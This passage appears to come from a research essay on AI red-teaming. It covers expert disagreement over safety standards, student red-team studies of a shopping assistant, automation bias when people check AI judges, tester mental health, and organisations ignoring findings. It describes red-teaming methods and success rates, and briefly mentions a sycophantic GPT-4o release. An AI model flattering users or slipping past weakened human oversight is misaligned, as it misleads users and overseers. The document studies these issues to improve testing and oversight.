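Using a model instead of the psychiatrists wouldn't avoid that decision. A model judge might give the same reply a 2 every time, but only because its training or instructions had settled the question, possibly without anyone noticing. That consistency is valuable if the standard is right, but it can't show whether it is.

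The chemical and biological safety specialists showed that experts don't always disagree this much. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Low agreement is useful to a developer because it may mean that the standard is vague or that the profession is divided. A developer who consulted only one expert would miss both possibilities.

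### Applying a standard and setting one

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad replies for these conversations and had outside experts review them. Automated tests then scored replies against the descriptions. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead and found 39% fewer undesirable replies on mental health. Their result supports the claim that the model improved, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gain in the automated tests.

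Models can help write a standard as well as apply it. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and physicians set the final criteria and their weights. Specialists accepted the model's version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Seeing a draft may have made them less critical, though two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had written which parts.

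The physicians' standard changed the scores. Hisada and colleagues compared it with a plain translation of the original and found that 17.7% of verdicts changed on the criteria that differed, while simply repeating the grading changed 7.3%. The translation kept foreign assumptions, such as American blood-pressure categories, so a judge that applied it perfectly could still have penalised advice that was correct in Japan.

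Once a standard exists, a program can check whether a secret appeared in a reply or whether an agent deleted a file. A model can judge whether a reply is a refusal or meets a specific criterion, if its judgments on a sample match those of qualified people. The evidence doesn't support relying on a model alone to judge whether a weapons protocol would work or how much danger a partial answer adds, even with a written standard.

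Setting the standard means deciding which harms count, how much harm is tolerable and whether a needless refusal is also a failure. It also means choosing between defensible professional views, such as those of the psychiatrists. A model can suggest answers and show how each would change the results. But the people responsible for the product have to make these decisions and answer for them, because the right standard depends on what the product is for and who would suffer from a mistake.

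## Dividing the work between people and machines

A team that tests with both people and programs must choose which does each task and which makes the final decision. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, developed one division of labour for testing an online shopping assistant and tried it with 71 testers.

### Testing a shopping assistant with AI help

The researchers, some of whom work at eBay, drew on earlier studies and on 15 meetings with three specialists in testing retail AI. They split the work into six tasks and decided whether machines, people with AI help, or people alone should do each one.

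| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to send the assistant | A program suggests messages, and the tester uses, edits or ignores them |
| Reading replies and deciding what to try next | The tester alone |
| Spotting failures | A program flags them, and the tester confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Writing the report | A program drafts it, and the tester edits and submits it |
| Grouping the findings from many tests | A program alone |
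| Deciding which findings matter | The company's specialists alone |

In February 2026, 71 students at an American university spent 12 minutes testing the assistant with AI help and 12 minutes testing it without help. Most had never done red-teaming, and about half got the help first. Their average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way.

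Part of this increase may come from how the students judged success. Each student decided whether their own attacks had worked, and in the assisted session they decided after seeing a program's assessment. They also rated 43% of their assisted attempts as high or critical severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. The students may have made better attacks, become more inclined to see failures, or both. Park and colleagues suggest that experts could judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from, which would separate the two explanations.

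The help also broadened the students' searches. On average, students tried 3.3 kinds of attack with help and 2.5 without. They also covered more types of product with help, but the range of failures they looked for hardly changed. As a group, the students had tried every kind of attack without help, so the suggestions mainly got more people to try the rarer ones.

The suggestions also influenced the attacks students wrote themselves. Those attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session and 4.4% in the unassisted one, so students may have learned from the examples. But six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one described starting to write in the AI's style. If this happened to all of a company's testers, each might search more widely while the team's attacks became more alike. The experiment had only two 12-minute sessions, so it can't show whether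 that happens.

Students rarely changed what the programs wrote for them, submitting 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. When the program flagged a failure, students entered the same category as the program 96% of the time. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

However, the students often disagreed with the program about whether an attack had succeeded. It flagged failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, but students counted only 51 as successful attacks, so they must have discounted at least 224 of the flags. They seem to have kept the program's labels even in those cases. The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often students would have chosen the same category unaided.

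### What specialists needed before acting

Park and colleagues then showed the students' results to four specialists who evaluate AI for online retailers. The specialists could see how often the students had tried each kind of attack, including the failures, and could open the conversations behind each number. Including the failures mattered because an attack that succeeds twice in three attempts needs a different response from one that succeeds twice in 300.

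They disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most common type of failure, another put severity before frequency, and a third would have escalated any privacy or fairness problem, however rare. A program that ranked the findings by one of these rules would have set the same priorities for all of them.

The specialists also wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix, to check that the fix had worked. The record of an attack therefore has to include the whole conversation, the reason it counted as a failure, and the versions of the assistant and the testing programs. Otherwise, fewer failures might mean that the assistant had improved or only that someone had changed the program that flags them.

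One specialist said that the job had changed from red-teaming to managing red-teaming agents. With automation, the group also had to evaluate the program that wrote the attacks. They wanted to know when it had last learned new techniques and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive.

### When a person approves a machine's verdict

Companies often describe a process as safe because a person checks the machine's work. The check adds much less if the person tends to agree with whatever the machine has decided. Suppose that a model judge misses 20% of failures, and so does a human reviewer working alone. If their mistakes are independent and a flag from either is enough, only 4% of failures get past both. Now suppose that the reviewer sees the model's verdict first and accepts it without further thought 90% of the time. The share that gets past both is

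0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 18.4%,

which is hardly better than using the model alone, although a person has approved every verdict.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of influence with a control group, which the shopping study lacked for its labels. They asked 410 people to label quotations from community discussions by theme, a task with several defensible answers, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. Those people adopted the suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed significantly. They also felt more confident than the control group but worked no faster.

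When the researchers then used the assisted labels to grade the models, the models scored significantly higher. Red teams use human labels to measure how often a model judge is wrong, so if people label the replies with the judge's verdicts in view, the judge will look more accurate than it is. Wan's blind labelling avoided this problem.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not return their willingness to its level without AI. This matters for red teams because "I can't tell" is often the right verdict on a weapons protocol or a medical answer, and a reason to call in a specialist.

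AI recommendations influence experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, participants gave an assessment, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final assessment. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's recommendation, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. This shows that a final verdict given after seeing the AI's is not an independent second opinion, even from an expert who had already formed a view. The shift isn't in itself evidence of error, since moving towards good advice is sensible.

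### Keeping the judgements independent

One remedy is to collect the human and machine verdicts separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

If *h* is the chance that each person is right, *a* is the chance that the AI is right, and all their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

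*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 − *h*).

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second sides with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. With *h* and *a* both at 80%, the method is right 89.6% of the time. If *h* falls to 51%, barely better than chance, the method is right about 66% of the time, which is worse than the AI's 80% alone.

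Berger and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. The independent method was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Having the AI explain its advice did not generally close the gap.

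The two methods differ most when a person and the AI disagree. The table shows how often such disagreements ended in the right answer.

| Who was right at first | Person sees the AI's advice and decides | Second person decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 80% | 47% |

People who got the AI's advice mostly stuck to their own view, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. They ignored good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice, so over-reliance was not the main problem in these data. The independent method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

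A red team can't assume that its judge is that good. Based on the figures in the table, the independent method does better only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. With a judge as unreliable as the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a second independent person might overrule a correct colleague too often. Berger and colleagues simulated their method from decisions people had already made, and none of the data came from red-teaming. Their result is a good reason to try independent verdicts in red-teaming, but not evidence that they would work equally well there.

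Their method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which adds to the cost. Accuracy rose most when the second person was a strong performer, so a team with few specialists could have ordinary testers judge everything and send a toxicologist or psychiatrist only the cases where the tester and the model disagree. That would still miss cases where both make the same mistake, so the specialist should also see a random sample of the cases where they agree.

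Another remedy, which takes fewer resources but has weaker support, is to have people judge before they see the AI's view. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's. AI help clearly improved decisions in both trials. But a diagnosis has a right answer, while red teams must also judge replies on which qualified people disagree, where the AI's influence can go unnoticed.

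Recording people's first verdicts before showing them the AI's also lets a team measure how often they change their minds and in which direction, whether or not this improves accuracy. Park and colleagues' system kept both verdicts when a student and the program disagreed, so the specialists could examine the disagreement.

### The strain on testers

Red-teamers often have to read disturbing material, and many have to invent it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that inventing it carries its own risks. A social media moderator looks at what others have posted, whereas a red-teamer might spend the day writing as a white supremacist or a child abuser and feel successful when the model responds in kind. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of a famous obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks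 to a character they knew was not real. They showed some stress even when the character communicated only by text.

There is little direct evidence about how the work affects red-teamers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming. According to Pendse and colleagues, the red-teamers in that research felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job, and some reported nightmares and intrusive thoughts. By contrast, many of the people who reviewed conversations for Anthropic's study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) said they enjoyed the work. Anthropic had suggested that they alternate the reviews with less harmful tasks, and it followed advice to pay for time rather than quotas.

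Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the effect before and after a session of the KAIST exercise. The 20 participants, all students or graduates of South Korea's less prestigious regional universities, spent up to 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like them. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. Several drew on their own lives, including a private tutor who recreated the way wealthy parents might talk about a tutor from one of these universities.

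Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and they came to believe that others viewed their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, yet 14 said the session was too short, and some felt empowered by protecting others. Without a control group, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from that of spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. They also measured only the immediate effect, and only on people who had passed a screening for signs of trauma.

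The researchers monitored participants for distress, let them stop at any time, and gave them a break with guided meditation and a debriefing. Nobody later reported lasting distress, but the researchers didn't test whether any of these measures prevented it.

Pendse and colleagues propose further measures from other professions. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, which a red-teamer could copy by using a separate account for attacks and talking afterwards about how the role felt. Managers could vary people's assignments, as some do for social workers. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has tested them on red teams. The published version of *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek out those services,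 so this doesn't show that the services fail. The finding about colleagues suggests that strict confidentiality agreements, which can stop testers from discussing their work, may remove a useful source of support.

### Whether automation removes the burden

A program that writes the attacks spares people from inventing them. Even partial distance from that work may help. Practitioners who used *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a tool that builds attacks around fictional characters, found it easier to explore harmful scenarios in the third person than in the first. However, the results might stray from what real users experience.

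But someone still has to read what the program produces, and there may be far more of it than human testers would produce. Kim and colleagues' participants made about four attempts each, whereas Perez and colleagues' program left more than 18,000 flagged replies to check. The amount matters for the mental health of the people checking. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a study at one company, found that moderators who saw harmful material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less often. In that study and an earlier one, between a quarter and a third of moderators had moderate to severe distress.

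A model can do much of the reading too, but people may have had to label disturbing material to train it. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. A red-teamer in China, interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), called this a chicken-and-egg problem because people have to label harmful content to build the tools that might protect them from it.

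Automation can reduce people's total exposure to harmful material if a filter built once saves many people from reading the same kind of material later. It can also shift that exposure from well-paid testers to contractors with less support, and change the work from inventing harmful material to reviewing it in bulk. No study has measured total exposure before and after a company automated its testing. A company that claims to have protected its staff this way should be able to say how many hours its own staff and its suppliers' staff still spend on such material.

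### When organisations ignore what testers find

Red-teaming findings are of little use if nobody acts on them. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. In most cases, testing began only after the product was finished, and sometimes just before release, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive.

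On the fifth day of an exercise, one tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied an AI weather forecasting system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. In both cases the testers had done their job, but the finding was unwelcome because of the trouble it would cause.

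Other organisations accepted the findings but set low standards for themselves. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company only wanted to avoid being the least compliant on AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single out the second least. Several teams mainly checked whether a model would produce terms on a banned list. One manager told testers not to use any attack already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it, so nobody checked whether they had.

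The testers often had little power to object. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A woman who worked at one company said its managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women because they thought women were less likely to quit. Most of the organisations offered no formal psychological support.

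These personal accounts can't show how common such problems are, because they come from a small group in one country, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. But the problem also occurs outside China. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite some testers' unease, and didn't heed early signs of the Hugging Face attack. Ren and colleagues, like Majumdar and colleagues, recommend starting red-teaming earlier in development. Better automated testing wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because a manager can ignore a program's report as easily as a person's.

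### Who answers for the risks that remain

Every test leaves some known failures that a company can't remove completely, and someone has to decide whether to release the product anyway. The argument from accountability is that this decision should be made by a person who can be held responsible for it. Berger and colleagues write that the law can hold a human expert responsible, but not an algorithm. They add that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses.

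The argument holds even if programs are better than people at finding failures. Suppose a program could find every failure in the shopping assistant and measure each one perfectly, and it showed that the assistant gives dangerous advice about supplements in 2% of relevant conversations. A stricter version would cut this to 0.2% but would also refuse 15% of harmless health questions. The company would still have to decide how much risk to some customers is acceptable to spare others inconvenience and avoid losing sales, and more testing couldn't settle that.

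A model might make a wise recommendation about which version to choose, but if a customer is poisoned, it can't be held to what it tells a court, pay compensation or lose its job. Similarly, software adds up a company's figures more reliably than any director could, but the directors still sign the accounts and answer for them. Having to answer for a decision also gives a person a reason to ask awkward questions before making it.

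A company can be liable without any particular person approving the risk, and this objection limits what the argument supports. The argument requires a named person to be responsible for the choices with the largest consequences, such as which harms to test for, what failure rate is tolerable and whether to release. It gives no reason for a person to confirm each of 10,000 verdicts, or to write attacks that a program could write better. Someone may reasonably delegate this work to programs, and would then have to answer for the decision to delegate.

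A more serious objection is that accountability can be a pretence. A company could have a junior employee sign off an AI-written report and then blame that employee when something goes wrong. The students who submitted 150 unedited reports were formally responsible for every word. The interns and junior testers in Ren and colleagues' study could not have stopped a release. Sign-off is meaningful only if the person signing has the authority to refuse, enough time to examine the evidence, and some evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking.
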